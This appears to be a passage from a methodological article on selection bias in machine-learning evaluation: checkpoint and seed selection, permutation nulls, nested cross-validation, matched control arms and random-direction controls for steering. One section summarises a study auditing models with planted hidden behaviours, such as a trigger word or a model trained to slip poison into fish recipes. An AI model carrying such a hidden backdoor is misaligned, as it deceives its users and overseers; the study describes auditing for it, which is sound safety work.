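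For groups defined by race and political ideology, flipping the sign of each item separately gave a p-value of 0.0005. But the 20 items in each pair share the same two descriptions of people, and their errors are related. When Robbani flipped all the items in a pair together, the p-value rose to 0.066. The search selected layer 11, which an earlier part of the study had singled out by another measure. Treated as a layer chosen in advance, it had a p-value of 0.0020. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 32, which gives 0.064, so the max-statistic test was no more lenient here.

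Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, searched for features of a language model that distinguish replies to introspective questions from replies to practical ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into many separate features, which produced about 32,000 candidates in one model. They divided the replies at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference over all features each time. This null included the search, but it treated every reply as independent, even though there were 100 replies to each of only 40 prompts and all replies to a prompt had the same label. Keeping each prompt's replies together in the random divisions would have produced more variable maxima and a higher cutoff. Replies about fascination and replies about soup recipes probably differ enough to pass the higher cutoff,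 but a subtler contrast might not.

Having few groups limits what a permutation test can show. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, three of the four symbol orderings produced only one distinct pair of prompts. Copying that pair adds no information, because all copies must be swapped together, leaving only two arrangements. The study required at least eight distinct pairs, which allow 256 arrangements, so it could test only one ordering.

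### The computing cost

The computing time depends on how much of the analysis uses the labels. Gracia could run 20,000 shuffles because the outcomes were used only in the final count, and the rankings stayed the same. The similarity measures that Gröger and colleagues studied are also quick to recompute in most cases. Shuffling the captions does not change either network's output, so a researcher can compute the distances between inputs once and then only reorder them. On a single older graphics card, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, although their thresholds were already stable after about 50.

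Probes take more compute because the researcher must refit them after each shuffle. With 100 shuffles and 48 blocks, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues needed 4,800 fits for one set of features. The multi-stage search for heads takes even more compute. Each trial tests 192 single heads and then about 500 combinations, so 99 trials require roughly 70,000 tests, each with several runs of the model on a batch of prompts.

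When the labels affect training, every shuffle requires a new training run. To reach a p-value of 5% by shuffling its training labels, the team with 20 checkpoints would need at least 19 extra runs and would have to save and test 20 checkpoints in each.

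## What a fresh test set corrects and what it leaves

Most researchers avoid retraining after every shuffle by choosing the best-scoring model on one set of test items and reporting its score on another. This removes the luck that helped the model get chosen. It does not show that the training examples made the model better, because models trained with different seeds can really differ in performance whatever examples they learn from.

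### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The team with 20 checkpoints and 200 prompts could proceed as follows:

1. Split the prompts at random into two halves of 100.
2. Score all 20 checkpoints on one half and pick the highest.
3. Score only that checkpoint on the other half and report this score.

If fine-tuning changed nothing and the errors are independent, the chosen checkpoint averages 15.6% on the half used to choose it and 10% on the other half. The team can therefore compare the reported score with the ordinary 10% baseline.

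Splitting the prompts leaves only 100 for each score, which raises its standard error from 2.1 to 3.0 points. A noisier selection score makes picking a mediocre checkpoint more likely. Xu and colleagues, who split tasks in this way to check a correction for leaderboards, note that halving the tasks multiplies the winner's bias by about √2.

Chang and colleagues used split halves to measure how much of a checkpoint's apparent gain is luck. In each of 75 fine-tuning runs, they chose a checkpoint on half of the test questions and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. They swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits. One of their rules picked the most accurate checkpoint. Another picked the checkpoint that most often gave the most common answer among all checkpoints of the run, which requires no answer key. In a separate analysis, they chose checkpoints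 on about 300 validation questions and scored them on the test questions. The table gives the average gains over the last checkpoint, in percentage points:

| Rule for choosing | Scored on the half used for choosing | Scored on the other half | Chosen on separate validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | +1.33 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.28 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
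| Lowest validation loss | – | – | −0.76 |

Almost all of the gain from choosing a checkpoint by accuracy disappeared on new questions. The 95% interval for the remaining gain is −0.22 to +0.34, so a small real gain is possible. The effect of test size also suggests that the original gain was mostly luck. The best checkpoint led the last one by 0.97 points on the full set of test questions and by 1.33 points when the set was halved. If the lead were entirely luck, halving the set would be expected to multiply it by √2, to 1.37 points.

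Choosing by agreement also inflated the score, although the rule never used the correct answers. The most common answer is often right, so a checkpoint that happens to match it on certain questions also tends to score well on them. The inflation was 0.31 points, about a quarter of the 1.29 points from choosing by accuracy. A smaller effect is expected because agreement is only a proxy for accuracy.

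A fresh test set can show that a checkpoint was poorly chosen, but it doesn't improve the choice. In 60 runs on mathematics, choosing by accuracy on 32 validation questions gave a checkpoint that was on average 0.31 points worse than the last one. With the full set of about 300 questions, the chosen checkpoint was as good as the last. Chang and colleagues then fixed their analysis in advance and trained 12 new models on commonsense questions. Going from 32 to 1,024 validation questions improved the choice by 0.87 points, but the chosen checkpoint still beat the last one by only 0.09 points, with an interval that included zero. It beat the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss by 1.05 points. A paper that compared its selection rule only with choosing by validation loss could therefore report a one-point gain even though keeping the last checkpoint would have done about as well.

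### Nested cross-validation and repeated splits

Setting half the data aside is wasteful when the researcher also needs the data for training. Cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds, trains on all but one fold, scores the model on the fold left out, and rotates until every fold has had its turn. But if the researcher compares many settings this way and reports the best average, that average contains luck like any other maximum. Nested cross-validation puts the choice inside a second loop:

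1. Divide the data into, say, five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, run ordinary cross-validation for every setting and pick the best.
3. Retrain with that setting on all four folds and score the model on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat this for each outer fold and average the five scores.
5. To get a model for use, choose a setting once more with all the data and retrain on all the data.

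*Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes this procedure, including the final retraining. Each outer fold may lead to a different setting, so the average does not describe any one model. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that picking the setting with the lowest error "defines a new training algorithm", and that the outer loop measures that algorithm's error. Alve's permutation test follows the same principle by repeating the whole analysis after every shuffle.

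Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings requires 500 training runs in the inner loops alone. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites evidence that nesting removes the inflation but makes the estimate more variable, and that the inflation is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) uses nesting despite the extra computation because it compares many prediction pipelines.

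*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that a researcher who only wants to know which type of classifier is best can skip nesting if the inflation is about the same for all of them. Fregonara and colleagues saw something similar when they tuned every architecture on the test set. The argument does not help a researcher who wants to report the accuracy itself, or who searched much harder for one type than for the others.

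Splitting also fails if the parts are not separate. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that nested cross-validation cannot fix wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample, or outer folds that divide members of the same group. If both halves of the team's prompts contain rewordings of the same questions, some of the luck that helped the winner on one half will also help it on the other.

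The result from a single random split depends partly on chance in how the data are divided. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023) finds that this randomness is often large enough to change how researchers interpret a result. It proposes averaging over more splits until the result is stable. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) offers a measure of how much the p-values from two independent sets of splits would differ. Without such a rule, a researcher could try several splits and keep the most favourable, which would reintroduce selection.

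Splitting the same dataset more times does not add data, however. *Regimes* (2026), a study of an automated improvement loop, tested the loop's changes on five splits of the same 500 questions. Two splits gave p-values below 0.05 (0.006 and 0.039), but only the lower one remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests. The study also cautions against treating the five held-out sets as independent, because they overlap.

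### A chosen checkpoint and five replies to each question

Repeated splits can show whether a published choice of checkpoint inflated a score. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied models with a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a rare trigger word. For each model, they trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that makes the model describe its behaviour in plain language. They saved eight checkpoints of each adapter and tested them on 100 general questions about the model's behaviour.

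Kutsyk and Zieliński chose checkpoints on these 100 questions and reported their scores on the same questions, which could have inflated the results. To check, they split the questions into random halves 200 times, each time choosing the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. The average held-out score was within 0.003 of the published score for each model. In six of seven cases, the checkpoint chosen most often was the one they had used.

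Some of this agreement is arithmetic, because if one checkpoint won on every half, averaging its scores over many random halves would give back its score on all 100 questions. The same checkpoints also kept winning, which is better evidence because it suggests that their leads did not depend on a few lucky questions.

In the remaining case, a model trained to slip poison into fish recipes, step 125 won most often, in 156 splits. Kutsyk and Zieliński kept step 25 because its reports described the behaviour in more general terms. Both checkpoints scored about equally well on the main measure, so this choice did not inflate that score. But the study also counts general reports, and on this model it found nine times as many as with a rival adapter. The splits checked only the main measure, so they do not correct for the effect of selection on that count.

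The splits also leave a practical problem for an auditor who does not yet know the behaviour. The score used for choosing is how often the reports match that behaviour, so the auditor cannot calculate it on any questions, fresh or not.

The main measure works like pass@k, counting a question as a hit if at least one of five sampled replies describes the behaviour. In an illustration from the study, 45% of replies match but 90% of questions are hits. If 5% of a model's replies matched by chance and the replies were independent, five tries would raise its hit rate to 23%. Kutsyk and Zieliński also gave five tries to the model without an adapter and to the rival adapter, so both baselines include the same kind of gain.

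Even when the number of tries is equal, hit rates distort the size of a difference. On a control model with no hidden behaviour, the hit rate for a harmless trait was 0.72 with the new adapter and 0.55 with none. If the replies were independent, the trait would appear in about 22% of single replies with the adapter and 15% without it.

The new adapter had eight checkpoints per model to choose from, while the rival was a single published adapter. Testing on held-out questions removes any gain that came from luck in choosing among the eight, but it leaves any real advantage from choosing the best stopping point for each model.

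### A search that helped only in hindsight

In that study, held-out scores confirmed the published ones. They can also reverse a conclusion, as Huang (2026) found in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* Repeated training runs end with different accuracies, and the logs of early training may predict part of the difference. A researcher who knows that a low early loss predicts a high final accuracy can use early loss as a covariate, which means subtracting the predicted part from each run's result. This leaves less noise in a comparison between two models.

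Huang trained three image-classifier architectures on three data sets, with 50 runs of each combination. The logs offered between 672 and 1,719 possible covariates per combination, which Huang sorted into five families, such as validation scores and gradient sizes. This gave 45 cases in which to look for the best covariate. Huang searched in two ways:

- **In hindsight:** choose the covariate with the strongest relation to final accuracy over all 50 runs, and use held-out runs only when estimating how much to subtract.
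- **Nested:** choose the covariate on about 40 runs, apply it to the other 10, and rotate.

The hindsight search reduced the noise in 44 of 45 cases, but the nested search increased it in 39. With hundreds of candidate statistics and only 40 runs, the strongest relation is often a coincidence, and subtracting an irrelevant statistic adds noise. For one small vision transformer, the best early validation statistic explained 23% of the variance in hindsight, but a nested search through all the logs increased the variance by 38%.

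Huang concludes that the logs contain useful signals that are hard to find with so few runs. For some models, though, the signals may not exist. If 672 independent statistics had no relation to accuracy, the best of them would typically explain about 20% of its variance over 50 runs. For the ResNet-18 architecture, the best statistic Huang found explained at most 18.8%. Real log statistics overlap, so chance would produce somewhat less than 20%, but it could still account for much of the apparent signal.

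A nested search can perform poorly even when some of the covariates it searches are useful. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, another architecture, a nested search through all the logs reduced the variance on all three data sets, by 13% to 34%. Huang also tested a covariate chosen in advance, the validation loss a third of the way through training. With 50 runs per model, it narrowed the confidence interval in eight of nine comparisons between models, though by at most 8.8%.

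### Ten seeds and no effect from training

Suppose the team trains ten seeds with its examples about uncertainty and ten without them, and the examples have no effect. In both groups, the seeds' true rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Testing each model on 200 prompts adds sampling error with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.1²), or 3.7 points. The best measured rate among the ten seeds trained with the examples is then, on average, 1.54 × 3.7, or 5.7 points, above 10%.

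By the earlier formula for real and lucky parts, 1.9 of these points are luck, so the winner's average falls from 15.7% to 13.8% on fresh prompts. The other 3.8 points are a real advantage, but it comes from the seed and not from the examples.

If the team tests the winner against the original model's 10% and ignores the differences between seeds, it will often credit the examples anyway. By the normal approximation, the results are:

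| Score tested | Average score | Cutoff for a 5% false-positive rate if seeds did not differ | Studies above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treated seed, picked at random | 10.0% | 13.5% | 17% |
| Best of ten, on the prompts used for choosing | 15.7% | 13.5% | 85% |
| Best of ten, on 200 fresh prompts | 13.8% | 13.5% | 53% |
| Best of ten, on 2,000 fresh prompts | 13.8% | 11.1% | 87% |

Fresh prompts reduce the error, but the team is still wrong in about half of studies. A larger fresh test set makes the team wrong more often, because it detects the chosen seed's real difference more reliably. Even without selection, a single seed exceeds the cutoff in 17% of studies.

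Only choosing the control seed in the same way removes the 3.8-point difference. The best of the ten control seeds would also average 13.8% on fresh prompts, so the expected difference between the winners is zero.

A 3-point spread between seeds is plausible, but the size of the spread depends on the behaviour. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of several recipes for training a model to refuse certain requests. Between seeds, the rate of refusing harmless requests on one test differed by up to 8 points, while the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3. Each figure is the largest of 35 differences, so a typical difference was smaller.

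In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three models trained with the same recipe but different seeds almost always reasoned in Greek, but they left out the requested answer line in 3%, 10% and 41% of replies. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7, so three seeds are far too few to measure the spread well.

### A claim about one model or about a recipe

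A recipe is everything that determines the result of training except the random draw: the original model, the data, the settings and the software. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) distinguishes comparing the best models that two architectures can produce from comparing the architectures themselves. A researcher who wants the best model should treat the seed as one more setting to optimise, while a researcher who wants to compare architectures needs results from many seeds of each. The team with ten seeds per arm faces the same choice:

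| What the team measures | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| The chosen seed on fresh prompts | How often this model admits uncertainty |
| Several new seeds, with none left out | What the recipe usually produces |
| Nested cross-validation | How well the whole procedure of choosing and training works on similar data |
| The best treated seed and the best of equally many control seeds, both on fresh prompts | Whether the examples lead to a better chosen model |
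| The averages of all treated and all control seeds | Whether the examples change the average rate |

Only the comparisons with control seeds can show that the examples caused a change,. The error bars on those comparisons have to include the differences between seeds. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, demonstrated this by comparing a training method with itself. For each of seven language tasks, such as finding names in text, they trained 100,000 networks that differed only in random seed and assigned them to two identical "approaches". They picked the best of 50 networks from each approach on development data and compared the two winners on test data.

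The selection was equal and the test data were fresh, so neither approach had an advantage. Yet a standard test with a 5% threshold found a significant difference in 9% to 29% of comparisons, depending on the task. The test accounted for the choice of test items but not for the variation between training runs. In the ten-seed example, ignoring that variation would give a false-positive rate of about 18% if the two winners' measurement errors were independent.

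Published models rarely come with the information needed to support a claim about the training recipe. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, sampled 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and read their documentation. It gave results from more than one training run for only three models. For two others, it described the released model as the best of three seeds but gave only that model's results.

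Choi and colleagues also tested 36 recipes for detecting false answers, running each one 59 times. Most runs of one recipe scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 fell below the required 0.70. A publisher who released the best of three such runs would have a working model about 99% of the time, but a customer who reran the recipe once would get a failed model about one time in five. A fresh test of the published model could not reveal the recipe's failure rate. Even after five runs without a failure, the true rate could be as high as 37% at 90% confidence, and it takes 22 such runs to bring that limit below 10%.

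A low failure rate may not carry over to other data. One training procedure never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but when Choi and colleagues applied it to dialogues, 20 of 29 runs failed.

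## Control models trained and chosen in the same way

A team can use control models to show that its training examples caused a behaviour only if the control and treated models get the same number of seeds, checkpoints and settings, the same tuning effort, and the same rule for picking a winner.

### What each control holds fixed

A control can differ from the treated models in one ingredient or in several, and each extra difference leaves another explanation open.

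| Control | What it shares with the treated models | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | The starting weights | Any effect of further training, and the choice among runs and checkpoints |
| Further training on neutral text | The starting weights, the amount of training and the number of choices | Any property of the examples, including their format and tone |
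| Further training on mismatched examples | All of that, plus the format, the questions and the kinds of reply | Which kind of reply goes with which question |
| The same training from random weights | The architecture and the examples | Anything the model had learned before |
| A random direction, for steering | The model, the layer and the size of the change | Any structure in the real direction, even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour |

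The right control depends on the claim being tested, and it is not always the closest match. Suppose a quarter of the team's training replies admit uncertainty, always on questions that the original model gets wrong. The team builds a mismatched control by attaching the same number of admissions to questions that the model gets right. Both sets of examples may raise the rate at which a model admits uncertainty from 10% to 25%, in which case comparing the two rates would hide the increase. The mismatched control suits the claim that the model learned when to admit uncertainty. To test whether the model admits uncertainty more often, the team needs control examples without admissions.

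### Running both arms

1. Name the ingredient that the claim is about. Write control examples that lack it but match the treated examples in number, length and format.
2. Before training, fix the number of seeds, the settings to try, the checkpoints to save, the rule for choosing among them and the test prompts.
3. Train both arms with the same software, and assign seeds and machines to the arms at random.
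4. Within each run, try all the settings, pick a setting and a checkpoint by the fixed rule, and score the pick on prompts that played no part in the choice. Each run then yields one score.
5. Subtract the average control score from the average treated score.
6. Reassign the scores to the two arms in every possible way and recalculate the difference each time. The p-value is the share of arrangements, counting the real one, whose difference is at least as large as the real difference.

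The team moves whole runs in step 6 because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. The number of runs therefore limits the p-value:

| Treated runs | Control runs | Possible arrangements | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

A team reaches the lowest value only if every treated run has a higher rate than every control run. In the ten-seed example, the measured rates had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs. If the examples raised the average by twice that, from 10% to 17.4%, this would happen in about 62% of studies with three runs per arm. Studies with five runs per arm would detect the same effect roughly 90% of the time.

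Comparing only the best run from each arm discards most of this information. If each arm has ten runs and the test statistic is the difference between the arms' best scores, the p-value depends only on how many treated runs rank above the best control run. It is 0.50 for one, 0.24 for two, 0.11 for three and 0.04 for four. So if the best run overall is treated and the second best is a control, the p-value is 0.50 however large the gap between them.

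If the runs come in pairs, for example because each pair shares a data split, the team should swap scores only within pairs. Pairing removes noise but leaves fewer possible arrangements of the scores. Five pairs allow 32 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03, or 0.06 for a two-sided test.

Many teams search for good settings once per arm and then train several seeds with the winning settings. All the seeds in an arm share any luck in that arm's search, and shuffling the seeds does not account for it. A team that cannot repeat the search for every run can use the same settings in both arms, but those settings may suit one arm better.

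### Adapters trained on the wrong errors

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, July 2026) used a placebo version of its training data. The study tested whether small code-writing models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, can use information about their own failed programs. One method put this information into an adapter by training it on a small set of examples, with the original weights frozen. For the placebo adapter, İşcan kept the format of the training data but reassigned the errors to the wrong tasks.

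Every arm had four attempts at each task. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests, as in pass@k.

| Arm | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 8 |
| Adapter trained on the right errors | 8 |
| Adapter trained on mismatched errors | 10 |

İşcan had registered a rule with two gates. An adapter must first beat the model without an adapter, which would show that some part of the training helped. It must then beat the placebo, which would show that the errors themselves helped. If an adapter passed only the first gate, its gain would be attributed to the form of the training. The real adapter failed the first gate.

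The placebo's two-task lead is not evidence that wrong errors help. Even if the two adapters differed on no other tasks, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.5. İşcan also does not conclude that the arms are equally good, because a study this small could miss a moderate benefit.

A second method put the error information into the prompt. On 40 hard tasks, the model solved 10 with prompts containing real error patterns and 12 with prompts that had the same layout but no relevant content. An earlier analysis in the project had found a gain of 6.0 percentage points for a method that allocated its attempts adaptively, but the gain disappeared when both sides of the comparison had the same number of attempts.

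Giving each arm the same number of attempts controls for luck in generating programs but not for luck in training. To control for both, a team would train several adapters per arm and shuffle them as in step 6.

### Random directions for steering

Controls for steering need much less compute than trained control models because a researcher can draw hundreds of random directions without training anything. Most of the compute goes to giving each random direction the same search that the real direction received.

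In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 50 trials per concept, each pairing any layer with one of nine strengths, and used earlier scores to choose the next pair. Like Hundia and colleagues, they found that the best layer varied. Many settings worked for some concepts, but for others a small change in layer or strength ruined the result. They conclude that testing at a single fixed layer can make a usable direction look useless.

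The same applies to random directions. If a researcher tests them only at the setting that scored best for the real direction, each gets one trial instead of the real direction's 50. If all 50 settings were equally good and their noise were independent, the best score would be about 2.2 standard errors too high by luck alone. The random directions also miss any real benefit from settings that suit them better.

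A selection-symmetric null repeats the 50-trial search for every random direction and keeps the best result for each. With 99 directions this takes 4,950 trials, each involving generating and grading replies. With 19 directions, the fewest that allow a p-value of 5%, it takes 950.

Researchers can avoid this by fixing the settings before they measure any behaviour. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the same strength and the same layer, about three quarters of the way through each model, for the real direction and for five random ones. The researchers did not search for better settings for either kind of direction, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Five random directions could not give a p-value below 1/6, but the researchers used them only to subtract the average effect of a random push.

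They also tested a variant that steers selected attention heads, and tuned its layers, heads and strength on validation data. As a control, they reversed the direction but kept the settings tuned for the original direction. They then kept only the models in which the tuned version had worked on average, which were three of the four. A null for those results would have to repeat both the tuning and the choice of models.

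### Null families that keep more of the real direction

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) repeat part of the search in their null baseline. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They built the real direction by averaging the differences in the model's activity within 128 pairs of examples. They then fitted the strength of every direction, real or random, so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They applied all directions at layer 28, so their null does not repeat the choice of layer.

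They drew 320 directions from each of three families. The real direction had an average effect of 4.23 on their scale.

| Null family | Source of each draw | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction, with equal probability | 2.35 | 0 |
| Main axes | A random mix of the eight axes along which the model's activity varies most | 3.84 | 0 |
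| Random signs | The real pairs, with the two members swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 |

After correction for testing three families, the p-values were 0.009, 0.009 and 0.016. The threshold fixed in advance was 0.01, so the real direction failed against random signs (0.016). It could not have passed in a first round with 100 draws per family, because the lowest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, about 0.03.

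Random signs are hard to beat because they preserve much of the real direction. If most pairs differ in a similar way, swapping some of them shortens the average but often leaves it pointing along the original line, forwards or backwards. Fitting the strength then compensates for the shorter length. A quarter of these draws had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction (1 means the same direction), and all four draws that beat the real direction had cosines above 0.8. Adding more pairs does not necessarily reduce this overlap.

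In the extreme case, all the pairs differ in exactly the same direction, so every draw is either the real direction or its reverse. About half the draws then tie with the real result, and the p-value is about 0.5 even if steering works perfectly. The test is still valid if the members of a pair are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. But a nonsignificant result is weak evidence against the real direction, so Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the null directions align with it.

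They also checked that a real direction can pass. A direction that makes a model continue English text in French beat all three families in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For this test, they chose each layer using only the examples they built the direction from.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, by contrast, the random directions were too easy to beat. The study preceded each question with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong answer. This made its three main models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The study then fitted a direction that encodes which answer the expert had named, edited the model's activity along it, and measured the effect on the model's later explanation of its choice.

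In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction had a larger effect than random directions that match the usual spread of the model's activity. But directions fitted in the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Researchers who used only the random directions as a control would have attributed the whole effect to the expert's answer. The effect was only 0.28% of the change caused by naming a different answer.

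The edits had no strength to tune. The study chose the layer where the fitted direction best identified the named answer, and reused that layer for both nulls instead of choosing again for each. The choice did not depend on the effects of any edits, so it could not favour a layer where edits happened to work, but it could still favour the real labels over the shuffled ones. Choosing the layer again after each shuffle would remove this advantage without any more edited runs.

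| Null | Strength | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| All three families of Luo and colleagues | Fitted again for each draw | Fixed, choice not repeated |
| Both nulls of *What Would Falsify It?* | Nothing to fit | Chosen for the real direction, choice not repeated |
| Random directions of Gao and colleagues | Fixed in advance for all directions | Fixed in advance for all directions |

Directions of equal length can still produce edits of very different sizes. Another model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard of *What Would Falsify It?* on one type of edit. In that test, the real direction changed the model's activity about three times as much as the shuffled-label directions and about twelve times as much as the random ones. The size of the edit could therefore explain the real direction's larger effect. Luo and colleagues avoid a similar problem by fitting the strength for each direction.

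### A control that was an unusual draw

A single random control can be misleading even if it is carefully matched. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) searched for attention heads that help the model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". To test a set of heads, Xu switched them off and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers.

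Intact Pythia 1B predicted the right continuation 4.05% of the time, and switching off 11 chosen heads reduced this to 0%. Switching off the random set raised it to 36.05%. Xu then drew eight more random sets, which gave 8.02% on average and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, all below the first. Xu tested several explanations for the first set's effect and found no consistent mechanism.

The chosen heads seem to account for a difference of 36 points when the control is the first random set, but only 8 points when it is the average of the other eight. The chosen heads still gave a lower accuracy than all nine random sets, but the p-value is 1/10, the lowest possible with nine sets. One random set reduced accuracy to 0.65%, nearly as low as the chosen heads did.

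In two other models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the first random set gave a fairly typical result. Xu therefore recommends at least five random sets if the control has a large or surprising effect, and considers one enough otherwise. But one unremarkable draw cannot show how much others would vary. If the first set for Pythia 1B had scored near 4%, this rule would have required no further draws, and the wide spread would have gone unnoticed. Redrawing only the surprising controls is also a form of selection, so fixing the number of draws in advance is safer.

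### Large gains from unequal arms

A control arm is also misleading if it differs from the treated arm in more than the ingredient under test. Dani and Liebe reported in 2026 that a short adaptation step greatly improved two pretrained models, BIOT and CBraMod, at detecting seizures in EEG recordings. The step trains the last block of the network further on unlabelled recordings, and a linear probe then learns to detect seizures from the network's output. The control arm used the same kind of probe without the adaptation step.

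In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) ran the released code in November 2026, rewrote it independently, and then changed one part at a time. The table gives the gain from adaptation in AUROC points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Comparison | BIOT | CBraMod |
|---|---|---|
| Published | +36.2 | +29.5 |
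| Adapted arm starts from random weights, original probe | +38.1 | +21.5 |
| Adapted arm starts from pretrained weights, original probe | +0.5 | +8.7 |
| Adapted arm starts from pretrained weights, corrected probe | −0.6 | +0.01 |

In the released code, the adapted arm started from random weights by default, and none of the supplied files changed that default. The control arm kept its pretrained weights, so the arms differed in their starting weights as well as in the adaptation. On the test set of only two patients, random weights happened to beat BIOT's pretrained weights by 35.8 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers rotated the test patients.

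CBraMod's probe was also flawed because it read from a layer meant for reconstructing the EEG signal, while dropout was randomly switching off parts of the network. When the probe read the encoder's output without dropout, the control arm's score rose from about 65 to 92, and adaptation gave no further improvement.

Matching the arms in these ways was enough to remove the headline gains. In other comparisons, some large gains remained when the probe was trained with a short, fixed recipe. Johny and Sankoorikal then gave every arm the same search over 30 settings, with up to 500 passes over the data and a stopping point chosen on validation data. With this equal tuning, two gains of about 21 points shrank to small effects that were indistinguishable from zero. Across 18 related comparisons with tuned probes, the average effects ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve were equivalent to zero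 within a margin of 3 points, and six remained unresolved.

None of the tested configurations reproduced the whole published table, so the defects in the released code may not fully explain the original numbers. The corrected probe was also chosen after earlier results had been seen, although it matches the published description of the method more closely.

### Equal tuning does not mean equal settings

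*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) paired each of six pretrained EEG models with a twin with the same architecture but random weights. For half of the models, a linear probe on the frozen twin did as well as or better than one on the frozen pretrained model on sleep staging and emotion recognition. The researchers chose the layer for each probe using validation data. Choosing it using the test data would have raised the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

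When Jeon and colleagues trained the whole networks, they deliberately used different learning rates for the pretrained and randomly initialized arms. A rate low enough for a pretrained model leaves a random one undertrained, so a shared rate would have exaggerated the benefit of pretraining. Only 5 of 30 gains exceeded twice the standard deviation between seeds, a threshold they treat as a rough guide because they had only five seeds per comparison. Giving both arms the same list of settings and the same number of trials, then using each arm's best setting, is fairer than using one shared setting.

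This principle has a longer history in machine learning. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best validation score for each number of settings tried, and found published comparisons whose conclusions changed with the amount of tuning. In the same year, Li and Talwalkar found that random search performed about as well as a leading automated method for designing neural networks. Such methods therefore need a baseline that is also chosen by search.

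### One checkpoint rule can favour one arm

Comparisons that apply the same rules to both models can still give different answers. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited systems that detect intruders from records of which programs touched which files and network connections. In one test on the CADETS benchmark, they compared a graph neural network, which combines information from connected items, with a simpler linear encoder. They trained ten models of each kind and gave them only the type of each item, such as process or file.

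In a comparison of a graph network with a linear encoder, the result depended on which of three rules was used to choose checkpoints from the same trained models. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on attack-free validation data gave the graph network a large advantage. With the last checkpoint, the averages were close and the linear encoder was slightly ahead. Choosing by test score also gave close averages. Each comparison applied the same rule to both kinds of model, so equal treatment alone cannot determine which result is right.

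The validation rule had picked the first available checkpoint for six of the ten linear models. Loss on attack-free data does not directly measure how well a model finds attacks, and here it favoured very early checkpoints mainly in one arm. A claim about the best way to train and choose a detector should include the checkpoint rule, while a claim about the encoders should either hold under several reasonable rules or name the rule it depends on.

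The rule did not always matter this much. Moon and colleagues also compared two full detectors with richer inputs, Orthrus (a graph network) and Velox (linear), using 40 trained models of each on two benchmarks. They scored the detectors from 0 to 1 on how many attack campaigns they found and at what precision. The leader stayed the same, but the lead changed:

| Benchmark and leader | Chosen by test score | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint |
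|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Choosing checkpoints by test score raised the averages by 0.16 to 0.33 compared with using the last checkpoint. On CADETS it added 0.25 to Orthrus but only 0.16 to Velox, so the inflation did not cancel in the comparison between them, unlike in most of the image and language comparisons by Fregonara and colleagues. Most of the inflation came from picking a different checkpoint for each model. Using one checkpoint chosen from the average test scores of the other 39 models gave results close to those of the last checkpoint.

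### What equal treatment leaves open

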